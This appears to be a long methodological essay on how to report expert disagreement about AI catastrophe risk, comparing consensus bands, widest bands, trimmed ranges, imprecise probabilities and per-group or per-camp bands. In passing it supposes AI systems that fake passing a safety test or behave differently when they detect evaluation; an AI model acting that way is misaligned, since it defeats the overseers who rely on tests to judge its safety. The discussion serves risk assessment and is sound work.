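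Suppose the first generalist on the five-forecaster panel admits to having answered about extinction and raises their estimate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. This removes three orders of magnitude of disagreement, but the team still records LL-8 because the developer's 1 in 5 remains the highest estimate. If the developer then concedes that 1 in 5 included disasters far smaller than the definition requires, and lowers it to 3 in 100, the result drops to LL-7. Because the result depends only on the highest estimate, a sceptic could persuade three of the four other members without changing it.

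Wisakanto and colleagues chose to use the highest estimate to prevent underestimation, and a safety engineer could reasonably defend that rule. Jackson and colleagues likewise suggest that enforcing a risk limit may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while ranking precautions doesn't. But the band this rule produces is a cautious upper estimate, and a reader who takes it for the panel's shared opinion will overestimate how worried the panel is. The band also depends on the team's size. Adding an assessor can raise the highest estimate but can't lower it, unless the newcomer persuades someone to lower theirs, so two teams from the same profession could report different bands merely because one was larger.

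The report card that goes to decision makers omits the spread in assessors' initial ratings. As Wisakanto and colleagues describe it, the card lists the date, the team's composition, details of the AI system and the assumptions about it, along with the highest risk level in each area and overall. A second document counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, but doesn't show how much assessors disagreed. A third records the completed scenarios and the reasons for their final levels. The underlying workbook preserves all inputs, so an auditor with access to it might be able to reconstruct the first round, but a minister who receives only the report card can't tell whether the team began one likelihood level apart or six. Adding the lowest and highest initial levels to the card would take one extra line.

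### What agreement is worth

A panel's estimates may converge because its members learned something, or because one of them argues well. Anonymity keeps Delphi panelists from deferring to famous names, but a fluent written rationale can still persuade them when it is wrong. IDEA includes a discussion, in which a confident speaker can sway the others, although each member gives the second estimate privately. In the recalibration protocol, the assessors must decide which high estimates are well justified, and they can only judge the arguments because they have no outcomes to check against.

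The ransomware study shows how hard it is to tell learning from persuasion. Murray and colleagues wanted to check whether the experts' ranges were sensible, but the true values were unknown, so they compared each expert with the group's average. They reasoned that an expert far from the average should give a wide range, while one close to it could give a narrow range. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted for being outliers and others hardly did. But this test compares experts with the group rather than with the facts, and the researchers acknowledge that "all experts might be far from the true value". An outlier with a narrow range could be overconfident or could be the only expert who is right.

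In the 2022 tournament, months of debate changed few minds about AI, so eloquent participants can't have distorted the estimates much. That eases the worry about persuasion, but the lack of movement is a bigger problem for the consensus band. If panel members don't converge, the assessor has to produce the single band with a formula or a rule, such as taking the highest estimate, and calling the result a consensus misrepresents how it was produced. Discussion probably helps more on narrow technical questions, where a participant can point to an overlooked fact, than on the chance of catastrophe this century.

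Estimates can also converge because dissenters drop out. Of Saeri and colleagues' 272 experts, 58 did not finish all three rounds. If people with unusual views are more likely to leave, the spread of estimates shrinks even if nobody changes their mind. Comparing the first and last answers of the same people would separate the effect of dropouts from changes of opinion.

Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about elicitation. Developers and testers measure what AI systems can do under controlled conditions, but a risk model has to account for what happens when attackers adapt and several things go wrong in sequence. Experts fill this gap with judgement, so elicitation partly substitutes for tests that don't exist yet. Relying on it too heavily leaves the uncertainty in experts' judgements, where it is harder to examine. Experts also struggle to give informed estimates without any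 data to start from. The workshop's participants considered specialists who know both AI and the field at risk the most valid source, but such people are scarce, and one risk model can take up to a month of their part-time work. Skilled generalist forecasters might replace them for some questions, but it is still unclear whether they can judge, say, how much a given AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

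On risk models, as opposed to panels, the participants leaned away from a single answer and expected the field to need several models with different assumptions. If these give similar results, confidence in the results should rise, and if they don't, the differences help identify which assumptions matter most. The same reasoning applies to experts, because an assessor who merges their estimates before asking why they differ loses the chance to find out.

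AI systems could supply estimates far more cheaply. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues had one language model answer as five experts, each with its own professional profile. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of unbounded quantities were up to 70% lower, and the simulated experts differed less from one another than the real ones did. Because the simulated experts all come from one model with the same training, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the model belongs to the class of systems being assessed. As models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their answers may become less trustworthy for this purpose.

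Using many different models doesn't solve the problem. The 241 models in Kauk's November 2026 study came from 33 developers, but their answers about extinction or permanent disempowerment still clustered around 10%. Newer models' answers were even closer together, with the standard deviation falling from 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 5, 2026 to 3.4 among those released from then on. Yet the newer models individually expressed more uncertainty, giving higher upper limits for the risk. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, which fits the suspicion that the models repeat their training data.

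The estimates rose with price, from 7% for a typical model among the cheapest to 13.2% for one among the most expensive. More expensive models tend to be more capable, so this might mean that more capable models estimate the risk more accurately, but price is a rough proxy for capability, and Kauk doesn't claim to have shown this. The median estimate was 10%, exactly on the boundary between LL-7 and LL-8, so even the models' unusually close agreement wouldn't settle which band to report.

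Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus about AI risk that doesn't exist among humans. This apparent consensus could spread to an expert panel. If several members consult a chatbot before making their first private estimate, their answers will no longer be independent, and the organisers may count the old surveys behind the chatbot's answers several times.

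## The case for the widest band

When a panel doesn't converge, the assessor can report the full range of its answers, which for the five-forecaster panel is 1 in 10 million to 1 in 5. The assessor then discards no estimates and doesn't have to decide how to weight superforecasters against AI researchers, a choice for which there is little evidence. Readers are also unlikely to mistake so wide a band for agreement. That mistake is the main danger with a consensus band.

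A regulator needs only the band when even the lowest estimate exceeds the legal limit. But if the limit is 1 in 1,000, the band shows only that some of the panel's estimates are above it and some below. Someone who thinks the evidence is too poor to settle whether the risk exceeds the limit will consider this the correct answer, and will see any single figure as a way of hiding the uncertainty.

### A set of probabilities in place of one

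This position rests on the theory of imprecise probabilities, which uses a set of probabilities to represent a belief that one number cannot capture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. You have seen the first tossed a hundred times, and about half the tosses landed heads. You know nothing about the second, which may be biased either way. Asked for a single probability of heads, you would probably say one half for both, although you know far more about the first. With sets, you can give one half for the first coin and everything from 0 to 1 for the second.

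The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a set of probabilities also represents a divided group better than a single probability does. Averaging can misrepresent even what the members agree on, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a calculation. Suppose two experts agree that two safeguards would fail independently. The first gives each failure a chance of 1/3, so the chance that both fail is 1/9. The second gives each a chance of 2/3, so the chance that both fail is 4/9. On average, the chance is 1/2 for each failure and 5/18, or about 28%, for both. But two independent failures with a chance of 1/2 each would coincide only 25% of the time. The averages therefore imply a link between the safeguards that both experts reject.

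This is a good argument for keeping the set, but the widest band keeps only its two ends. The encyclopedia uses an urn to show that the ends alone leave out information. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The chances of drawing blue and of drawing yellow each lie between 0 and 2/3. Someone who sees only these two bands can't tell that if one chance is 2/3, the other must be 0. The theory therefore supports printing all five of the panel's estimates more than printing only the lowest and highest.

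Sets also respond oddly to new evidence. Suppose all five forecasters agree that some warning sign is 100 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. When the sign appears, the first generalist's estimate should rise from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 100,000, and the developer's from 20% to 96%. But no evidence can change an estimate that starts at exactly 0% or exactly 100%. If a survey includes both answers, as the large survey of AI researchers did, its widest band will stay at 0% to 100% whatever happens, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

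New evidence can even widen a band. Two experts might both put the risk at 1% before an AI system takes a safety test that it has an even chance of passing. One trusts the test and would go down to 0.2% after a pass and up to 1.8% after a failure. The other suspects that a dangerous system would fake a pass, and would do the reverse. Whatever the result, their estimates will then differ by a factor of nine, although neither expert has reasoned badly. Philosophers call this dilation, and some consider it a serious defect of the theory. For a panel, the wider band seems more like an accurate record, since the test exposed a disagreement that the matching estimates had hidden.

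### Calculating with bands

Probability bounds analysis applies the same idea in engineering. The analyst enters a lower and an upper limit for each quantity and calculates limits for the result. Suppose the chance that an AI system acquires a dangerous ability is between 10% and 50%, the chance that somebody then misuses it is between 1% and 20%, and the chance that the misuse causes a catastrophe is between 1% and 10%. Multiplying the three lower limits gives 1 in 100,000, and multiplying the three upper limits gives 1 in 100. The result spans a factor of 1,000, although no input spans more than a factor of 20. For quantities that can take many values, such as the number of deaths, the analyst uses a probability box, which is a pair of curves that must enclose the true distribution.

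The method is most useful when nobody knows how two events are related. If each of two safeguards has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail could be anywhere from zero, if the failures never coincide, to 10%, if the same flaw defeats both. Many analysts would put it at 1%, which tacitly assumes the failures are independent. Bounds analysis gives the full range, and so avoids that assumption, which could make the risk look ten times too small.

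*Risk assessment under deep uncertainty* (Shortridge, Aven and Guikema, 2017) compares three methods for assessing hazards that analysts know too little about to give ordinary probabilities. The methods are probability bounds, a verbal description of the main uncertainties, and robust decision making, which looks for policies that hold up under many assumptions. When applied to the same simple problem, they didn't always have the same implications for decisions. An assessor who chooses bounds to stay neutral may therefore still influence the outcome.

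Wisakanto and colleagues cite this comparison to support their own likelihood levels, each a factor of ten wide. But their levels have a fixed width, while the width of a panel's widest band depends on who is on the panel. The guarantee behind bounds analysis also holds only if the input ranges contain the true values. A band from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 5 would miss the true probability if all five forecasts were too low or all five were too high.

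### Acting on the worst case, or on most cases

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines several rules for making decisions with a set of probabilities. Under the most cautious rule, a decision-maker works out how each policy would do on average under every probability in the set, then chooses the policy whose worst average is best. On the five-forecaster panel, this means planning as though the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 5, which is less extreme than planning as though catastrophe were certain.

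Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost 4% of the damage the catastrophe would do. On the developer's estimate, it reduces the expected damage by 10% of that total, so it is well worth buying. On the second domain expert's estimate of 3 in 100, the reduction is only 1.5%, and on the other three estimates it is even smaller. A regulator who follows the worst-case rule buys the precaution anyway, although on four of the five estimates it costs more than it saves. Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules give too much weight to the extreme members of the set.

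A milder version, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and best results. It hardly helps here, because when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, the average is practically a fixed share of the highest one. With equal weights, the regulator would act on a risk of 10%, halfway between the highest estimate of 1 in 5 and the lowest of 1 in 10 million. Raising the lowest estimate to 1 in 1,000 would change that figure only to 10.05%.

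Worst-case reasoning can also go wrong when people apply it to one decision at a time. Suppose someone is offered two bets on the same toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case refuses both, although taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Judging the bets together avoids this mistake, but a government whose departments each assess their own measures may never assess those measures together.

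In robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, an analyst starts with a set of policies, simulates them in many plausible futures, and looks for one that does tolerably well in most. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, offer the method as an alternative to planning for one best-estimate future. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application to climate policy, which compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions. The study measured each policy's regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best policy for that future. The combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and if the new technologies either became cheaper at scale or spread as people learned about them. A minister can use a result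 like this without first deciding which future is most likely.

The same approach could work for AI, but the analyst would need more than the two ends of a band. An analyst who says that a policy does well on "most" estimates has to count them, which gives each one equal weight. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that this brings back the single probability that the method was supposed to avoid. If each of the panel's five estimates has an equal chance of being right, the overall risk is their mean, about 4.7%. The analyst could reply that the estimates aren't rival candidates for one true probability, so their weights aren't probabilities either. But an assessor who tells readers that the truth lies somewhere in the band can't give that reply.

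*A subjective Bayesian framework for synthesizing deep uncertainties*, a paper on climate risk, warns that giving all projections equal weight can also underestimate risks and hide deep uncertainty. It instead uses a small set of probability distributions, which would keep some of the disagreement visible and give a decision maker only a few cases to compare.

### How easily the edges move

The five-forecaster panel's band covers more than six orders of magnitude, and half of that comes from the first generalist, without whom the band would start at 1 in 10,000. If a sixth member answered 1 in a trillion, the band would grow by another five orders. If they answered zero, it would have no lower end on a logarithmic scale. If they answered "anything from 0% to 100%, nobody can know", the other five answers would be irrelevant to the band.

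Adding people to a panel can widen the band but never narrow it, so its width depends partly on the size of the panel. Suppose the estimates in some profession follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of people within a factor of ten of the middle. The widest band would then cover 2.3 orders of magnitude on average for a five-person panel and 5 for a hundred-person panel. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest would be hundreds of times larger in the larger panel, so a reader comparing the two bands would think its members disagreed far more, although both panels came from the same profession.

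This also makes the band easy to manipulate. If 99 people answer 1% and one campaigner answers 90%, the median stays at 1% and the mean rises to 1.89%, but the top of the band rises to 90%. Someone who wants policymakers to dismiss the exercise can pull the bottom of the band to zero by answering 0%. An organiser can get either result more discreetly by choosing whom to invite.

A band also doesn't show whether many experts or none gave answers near its middle. Suppose 100 experts produce a band from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 5. Ninety-eight of them might have answered about 1 in 250, with one outlier at each end, or fifty might have answered at each end, with nobody in between. In the second case there are two schools of thought, and finding out which is right would be worth a lot of money, while in the first there may be little to investigate. Readers who want one number will probably take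 the midpoint, which for the five-forecaster panel is 10% on an ordinary scale and about 1 in 7,000 on a logarithmic one.

### Trimming the ends

The usual fix is to report a trimmed range, such as the 10th to the 90th percentile. On a panel of a hundred, this leaves out roughly the ten lowest and ten highest answers, so a single zero or a single campaigner no longer sets an end of the band. The width also stops growing as more people answer, and for the profession just described it would settle at about 2.6 orders of magnitude. Trimming works less well on small panels. Leaving out one person at each end of the five-forecaster panel removes 40% of its members and gives a band of 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 100.

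But trimming can delete a warning. Suppose eight experts out of a hundred have worked with a system that behaves differently when it detects a test, and they put the risk at 50%, while the other 92 say 1% or less. The 90th percentile is then at most 1%, and the report omits the eight experts' view entirely. If twelve experts had seen the same thing, the top of the range would have been 50%, even though the danger was the same.

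Trimming also gives up the widest band's best feature, because it assigns no weight to the estimates it excludes. An assessor could limit the damage by stating how many answers fell above and below the range, and what reasons the respondents outside it gave. That would take a few lines and let readers judge whether the outliers were careless or well informed.

### The optimizer's curse

Another objection applies to anyone who acts on the top of the band. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even when the estimates are unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be one that erred upward. In the paper's simplest case, where three options have equal true value and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The effect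 weakens as the true values move apart, because the best option then has the highest estimate more often. When the true values are one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the 0.22 given in the original paper.

The curse is strongest when everyone is estimating the same probability, as the members of a panel on AI catastrophe are. If their errors are independent, are as likely to be upward as downward, and have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the highest of five estimates will typically be about 15 times too high, and the highest of a hundred about 300 times too high. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the top of the hundred-person band would be around 1 in 3.

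Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. Before comparing estimates, the analyst moves each one towards a value that seemed reasonable beforehand, and moves the noisier ones further. For AI catastrophe, people disagree about that very value. Moving the developer's 1 in 5 halfway towards 1 in 10,000, on a logarithmic scale, gives about 1 in 220, while moving it halfway towards 1 in 100 gives about 1 in 22.

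Defenders of precaution can accept all of this and still act on a high estimate, because they needn't believe it is the most likely one. Mogensen and Thorstad describe the worry that a policy that is best on someone's best guess may be catastrophic on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. An unnecessary safeguard wastes money and delays useful products, but a government can repeal it, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. Correcting for the curse also makes sense only if the highest estimate is high by chance. If it comes from someone who has noticed something the others haven't, moving it towards the middle discards the most valuable answer on the panel.

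The precautionary argument supports a margin of safety, but it is a poor reason to let the highest answer set the size of that margin, which could then grow with every person the organisers invited. A regulator who wants to assume ten times the central estimate can openly state and defend that factor. The argument is weaker still when a government has to divide a budget among several threats. If it ranks AI, pandemics and nuclear war by the tops of their widest bands, it will tend to favour whichever threat experts disagree about most, leaving less money for the others even if that threat is overestimated.

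## The case for separate bands per group

An assessor who distrusts both the consensus band and the widest band can report one band for each group of experts and leave the comparison to the reader. An early argument for this comes from climate policy. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, advised analysts who have trouble combining experts' opinions to treat the trouble as a "warning flag" and ask whether anyone needs a combined opinion, rather than look for a better formula.

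### A share of experts is not a probability

Keith objects that the share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is right. On the five-forecaster panel, three members put the chance of catastrophe above 1 in 1,000, but that doesn't make it 60% likely that they are right. If the organisers invited five more people who agreed with the generalists, the share would fall to 30% without any new evidence about AI.

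Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many expert elicitations on climate and energy, recommended choosing experts to cover every major school of thought in a field, with no attempt at a representative sample. He made the recommendation in a 2014 talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*. An opinion pollster wants to know what share of a population holds each view, but counting the members of a panel chosen Morgan's way can't show that. A guide to uncertainty that Morgan, Keith and six co-authors wrote for the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP) also warns that a single outlier may be right and everyone else wrong.

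Keith also distinguishes between disagreeing about a number and disagreeing about how the world works. Suppose two experts agree that the main danger is criminals using AI, and differ only over whether 100 or 300 groups will try. Either could comfortably use the average, 200, in their own calculation. Now suppose one expert thinks AI will remain a tool and puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, while the other expects AI systems to pursue goals of their own and puts it at 1 in 5. The average is about 10%, which follows from neither theory. Better evidence would probably move an informed person from the average towards one of the two estimates. Morgan makes the same point about experts with very different models, whose combined distribution "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment".

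Morgan's firmest advice concerns non-linear models, in which the result doesn't change in proportion to the input. Suppose one expert expects AI-assisted attacks to double every four months and another expects them to double every twelve. The first expects 64 times as many attacks after two years and the second expects 4 times as many, an average of 34. An assessor who instead averages the doubling times gets eight months, and so only 8 times as many attacks. Running the model separately for each expert avoids this error and shows how much the disagreement matters.

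None of this rules out combining estimates. According to the CCSP guide, when experts' ranges overlap a good deal, the choice of method makes little difference to the result, so an assessor can safely pick a simple one. When schools of thought have ranges that hardly overlap, the guide recommends a separate analysis for each. The five-forecaster panel looks more like the second case, since no two members share a likelihood level. But whether the members belong to different schools depends on their reasons, which their estimates don't show.

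### Who needs the estimate

Keith complained that too much climate analysis seemed to be written for a "benevolent world dictator" who would weigh all the costs and benefits and then act. Such an analysis runs from causes to final damage in one calculation, so it has to combine the experts' judgments. But no such dictator exists, and designing the analysis for one encourages analysts to leave out awkward features of the problem, such as how much it varies from place to place. Keith preferred less ambitious analyses that suit the people who will use them.

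Among those making decisions about AI, a regulator enforcing a fixed limit on risk is most like the dictator, so it has the strongest case for using a combined estimate. But the regulator may have to defend its decision in court, and would then want to know which experts the decision depended on.

A company board can often decide whether to pay for a precaution without a combined estimate of the risk. For example, the precaution from the discussion of worst-case rules halves the risk and costs 4% of the damage a catastrophe would do, so it is worth buying only if the risk exceeds 8%. The generalists' and domain experts' bands both lie entirely below 8%, and the developer's band of 10% to 100% lies entirely above it. The board can therefore see that its choice depends on whether it believes the developer. A consensus band of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would have led the board to reject the precaution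 without seeing that the developer's estimate supports buying it.

Members of a parliament have different voters and different ideas about how much danger is acceptable, so they can use the same set of bands to argue for different laws. An average is even less useful to an organisation that funds research. It wants to know where experts disagree and why, because a study that could settle a large disagreement is probably worth more than one that confirms what they already agree on.

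### What a reader learns from results by group

Forecasting researchers already publish much of their work on AI with separate results for each group. Karger and colleagues reported the 2022 tournament's results separately for specialists and generalists, and Murphy and colleagues do the same for experts, superforecasters and the public. Their Longitudinal Expert AI Panel included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public in its first three waves. If they had pooled everyone, the public would have outnumbered the other two groups combined by more than three to one.

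Separate results for experts and superforecasters show that neither group consistently expects more AI progress, so superforecasters are not simply the sceptics. The median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster predicted 8%. But experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 25% of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while superforecasters expected 45%. Murphy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in 69% of the forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress.

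Agreement between groups can be informative too. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the panel's ninth wave, the public gave a 35% chance of a major harm event by 2050, about half of what experts and superforecasters gave. The superforecasters' figure was slightly higher than the experts'. Experts might exaggerate such a danger because they work on it, but that wouldn't explain the figure from superforecasters, who are generalists. The two groups could still share a mistake, especially if they read the same news about AI.

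### Whether professions are the right groups

Separate bands are most useful when people within a group agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. On AI catastrophe, the usual groups do badly by this standard, because answers within a group differ far more than the groups' medians do. Suppose two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight, as the tournament's did for extinction by 2100, and the answers in each group follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the less worried group would give the higher estimate about a third of the time. Group membership would account for only about 8% of the variation in answers.

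Murphy and colleagues looked for finer divisions among their experts by comparing computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff, two professions at a time, on 68 forecasts about AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. So there was little sign of the familiar division between skeptical economists and enthusiastic employees of AI companies. The experts did disagree, but their professions didn't explain why. For example, a quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 10% or less of new drug sales in 2040, and another quarter expected 50% or more.

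The test could easily have missed moderate differences. With about 70 people in each profession, it would reliably detect a difference only if a random member of one profession gave a higher forecast than a random member of the other at least about 64% of the time. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller groups reduce the statistical power of their comparisons. They also asked about progress and adoption, and professions that expect the same progress may still disagree about whether it could kill a tenth of humanity. The CCSP guide cites a case where profession did matter, a 1994 survey in which social and natural scientists differed systematically over the damage from climate change.

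An older survey found larger differences on the danger itself. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014) asked four groups to assume that machines would one day match humans in most professions and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to existential catastrophe. Theorists from two conferences, one on the theory of AI and one on human-level AI, gave catastrophe 18% and 24% respectively. Members of a Greek AI association gave it 6%, and the most-cited AI researchers gave it 8%. The figure for all respondents was 18%, but counting each group equally would have made it 14%. Murphy and colleagues note that the theorists were more worried and also more likely to reply, so the overall figure partly reflects differences in response rates.

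The same problem affects any group whose members choose whether to join. Murphy and colleagues found ties to effective altruism among 28% of their respondents but only 14% of the people they had invited. Staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. When the researchers weighted the responses to match the invitation list, the main results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences. Of the 1,640 industry professionals on their expanded list, 57 took part, and the rest may hold different views for reasons unrelated to age, employer or effective altruism.

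Saeri and colleagues raise a similar worry about their 272 specialists, who may be more concerned about AI than the wider field because they volunteered for a survey about its risks. Each specialist also rated only the risks closest to their own work, which may be the ones that worry them most. A public event at Harvard University about the risk of human extinction from AI is an extreme case, because most people who attend such an event already take the idea seriously. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's average estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5% before the event. AI researchers averaged 16.2% on a nearly identical question in 2023.

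Some groups are also tiny. The 2022 tournament had only 15 specialists in general catastrophic risk and 14 in nuclear war. With 15 people, a 95% confidence interval for the median of the wider profession runs roughly from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest. If those two answers differ by a factor of ten, the data can't show which likelihood level the profession's median falls in.

Finally, the organisers decide where the boundaries between groups fall. Murphy and colleagues might find someone through a well-cited computer science paper but count that person as industry because they had since joined an AI company. This rule is sensible, but another sensible rule would have produced different groups.

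### The charge of false balance

Separate bands invite the charge of false balance, which journalists face when they give a handful of dissenters as much space as the scientists they dispute. If an assessor prints a band from five people beside one from three hundred, in the same type and size, many readers will assume they deserve equal weight. The assessor can also skew readers' impressions by splitting groups. Dividing the domain experts into computer scientists, economists and policy staff would turn one band of high risk estimates into three without changing anybody's opinion.

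The usual reply is that an assessor can print each group's size and forecasting record next to its band. For the five-forecaster panel, one line might read: "Generalists: 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. These two people have good records on questions up to two years ahead, but no record on questions like this." In the developer's line, the assessor would note that the band comes from one person, whose company sells AI. These notes take little space, so the assessor would have little excuse for leaving them out.

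A reader who sees "300 people" beside one band and "5 people" beside another will be tempted to favour the larger group, but Keith objects that the number of people holding a view doesn't measure its chance of being right. Size does show how much a group's median might have changed if the organisers had invited other members of the same profession. A forecasting record is better evidence, but only if success on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones, and nobody has yet shown that it does for AI catastrophe.

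Pooling raises the same issue, since any overall average gives each group some weight. Murphy and colleagues gave the four professions equal weight in their overall results, although 119 of the experts worked in policy and only 68 were economists. Equal weighting could be seen as false balance too, or as a reasonable way to stop the largest group from dominating. Separate bands at least let readers apply different weights.

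Morgan's more basic doubt is that in some fields people know a great deal and still can't predict outcomes. Morgan thinks this is more likely the more an outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Morgan adds that elicitation should build on the best available research and be used only when that research can't support a timely decision. If nobody can predict AI catastrophe, three bands from three groups are no better than one, however carefully the assessor labels them.

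### Dots, camps and scenarios

The simplest alternative to grouping people by profession is to print every answer as a dot on a logarithmic scale. Readers can then tell a panel with two opposed clusters from one with a large cluster and two outliers, which the widest band can't show. Colouring the dots by profession would also let readers judge whether profession matters. The plot fits Morgan's preference for displaying the range of expert judgement over combining it. However, it still needs a separate place for answers of zero, and it doesn't explain anyone's reasons. It also makes it very easy to count how many experts hold each view. An assessor seems to have little reason to print anything less for a five-person panel, but a minister comparing twenty risks may not want twenty plots.

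Another option is to group people by what they believe. Suppose the panel's five forecasters gave reasons that fell into three groups.

| Belief | Members | Band | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lack the means to kill a tenth of humanity | First generalist | 1 in 10 million (one estimate) | n/a |
| Smaller disasters would bring protective rules in time | Second generalist, first domain expert | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 250 | 40 |
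| Rules would come too late | Second domain expert, developer | 3 in 100 to 1 in 5 | 7 |

When the assessor grouped the panel by profession, the generalists' band covered a factor of 1,000. Here the widest band covers a factor of 40, and each band comes with a reason readers can examine. Someone who learns that governments have responded quickly to a smaller AI disaster would know which camp to take more seriously, but not which profession's band to trust more.

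The Forecasting Research Institute took a similar approach when it recruited sceptical and concerned forecasters for its adversarial collaboration. But defining camps by their level of concern is partly circular. If organisers put people with high estimates in one group and people with low estimates in another, the groups' estimates are bound to differ. To avoid this, an assessor can define the camps by beliefs about causes, and assign people to them before asking for any probabilities. Answers from people who fit no camp, or who put a 60% chance on one belief and 40% on another, also belong in the report, because leaving them out would make the camps look further apart than the experts are.

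An assessor can instead state a scenario and ask everyone what the risk would be if it came true, as the ninth wave did for slow and rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated a yearly risk under thirteen assumptions about what AI models can do. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if models gained certain capabilities. Testers can check whether a model has those capabilities, and if it does, a government can move to the higher figure without reconvening the panel or deciding which profession to trust.

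The overall risk depends on how likely each scenario is as well as on the risk within it, so scenario bands alone don't give it. Estimates of scenario likelihood can be misread. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated what share of the panel would eventually pick "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030. The average estimate was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as the average expert's probability of rapid progress. The two quantities can differ, because experts who all knew that progress would end up between moderate and rapid might still expect 40% of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute changed the wording in its report after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An assessor who used the 23% to weight the risk under rapid progress would be treating a share of experts as a probability, which is the mistake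 Keith warned against.

Scenarios can also distort the estimates themselves. In a later talk, *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan listed concerns about using scenarios to think about the future. One plausible problem is that people judge an event to be more likely when they can easily imagine it, so a vivid account of rapid AI progress could raise estimates of everything that might follow. Short descriptions that stick to testable facts should reduce this effect.

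An assessor can also give a separate band for each camp under each scenario, since people who accept the same scenario may still disagree, as they did in the tournament's follow-up survey. Three camps and two scenarios would give six bands, which is a lot for a minister to read. But an official could check which scenario was coming true and set aside the three bands for the other.

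## The case against giving policymakers any probability

All of these formats assume that experts' probabilities are worth reporting to a government. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagree. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are guesses, and that expressing them as numbers makes them look like measurements. They object to governments restricting people's freedom because of such forecasts, but not to researchers making them or companies using them privately.

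Critics object partly on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, would owe an explanation to everyone who benefits from them. Telling these people that experts put the risk at 3% explains little unless the experts can show how they arrived at that number.

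### Three ways to justify a number

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident by looking at similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for today's technology.

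A forecaster could also use a well-tested model, as scientists do for asteroid impacts. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. With AI, the outcome depends on technical progress and governance, which nobody can model in this way. Some researchers predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than those about asteroids, and the prediction doesn't address loss of control.

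That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the written explanations from the 2022 tournament, they found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One example was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the lowest quarter of the superforecasters' were too small to see on the published graph. They argue that a good record on other questions can't show whether someone can forecast such rare events well.

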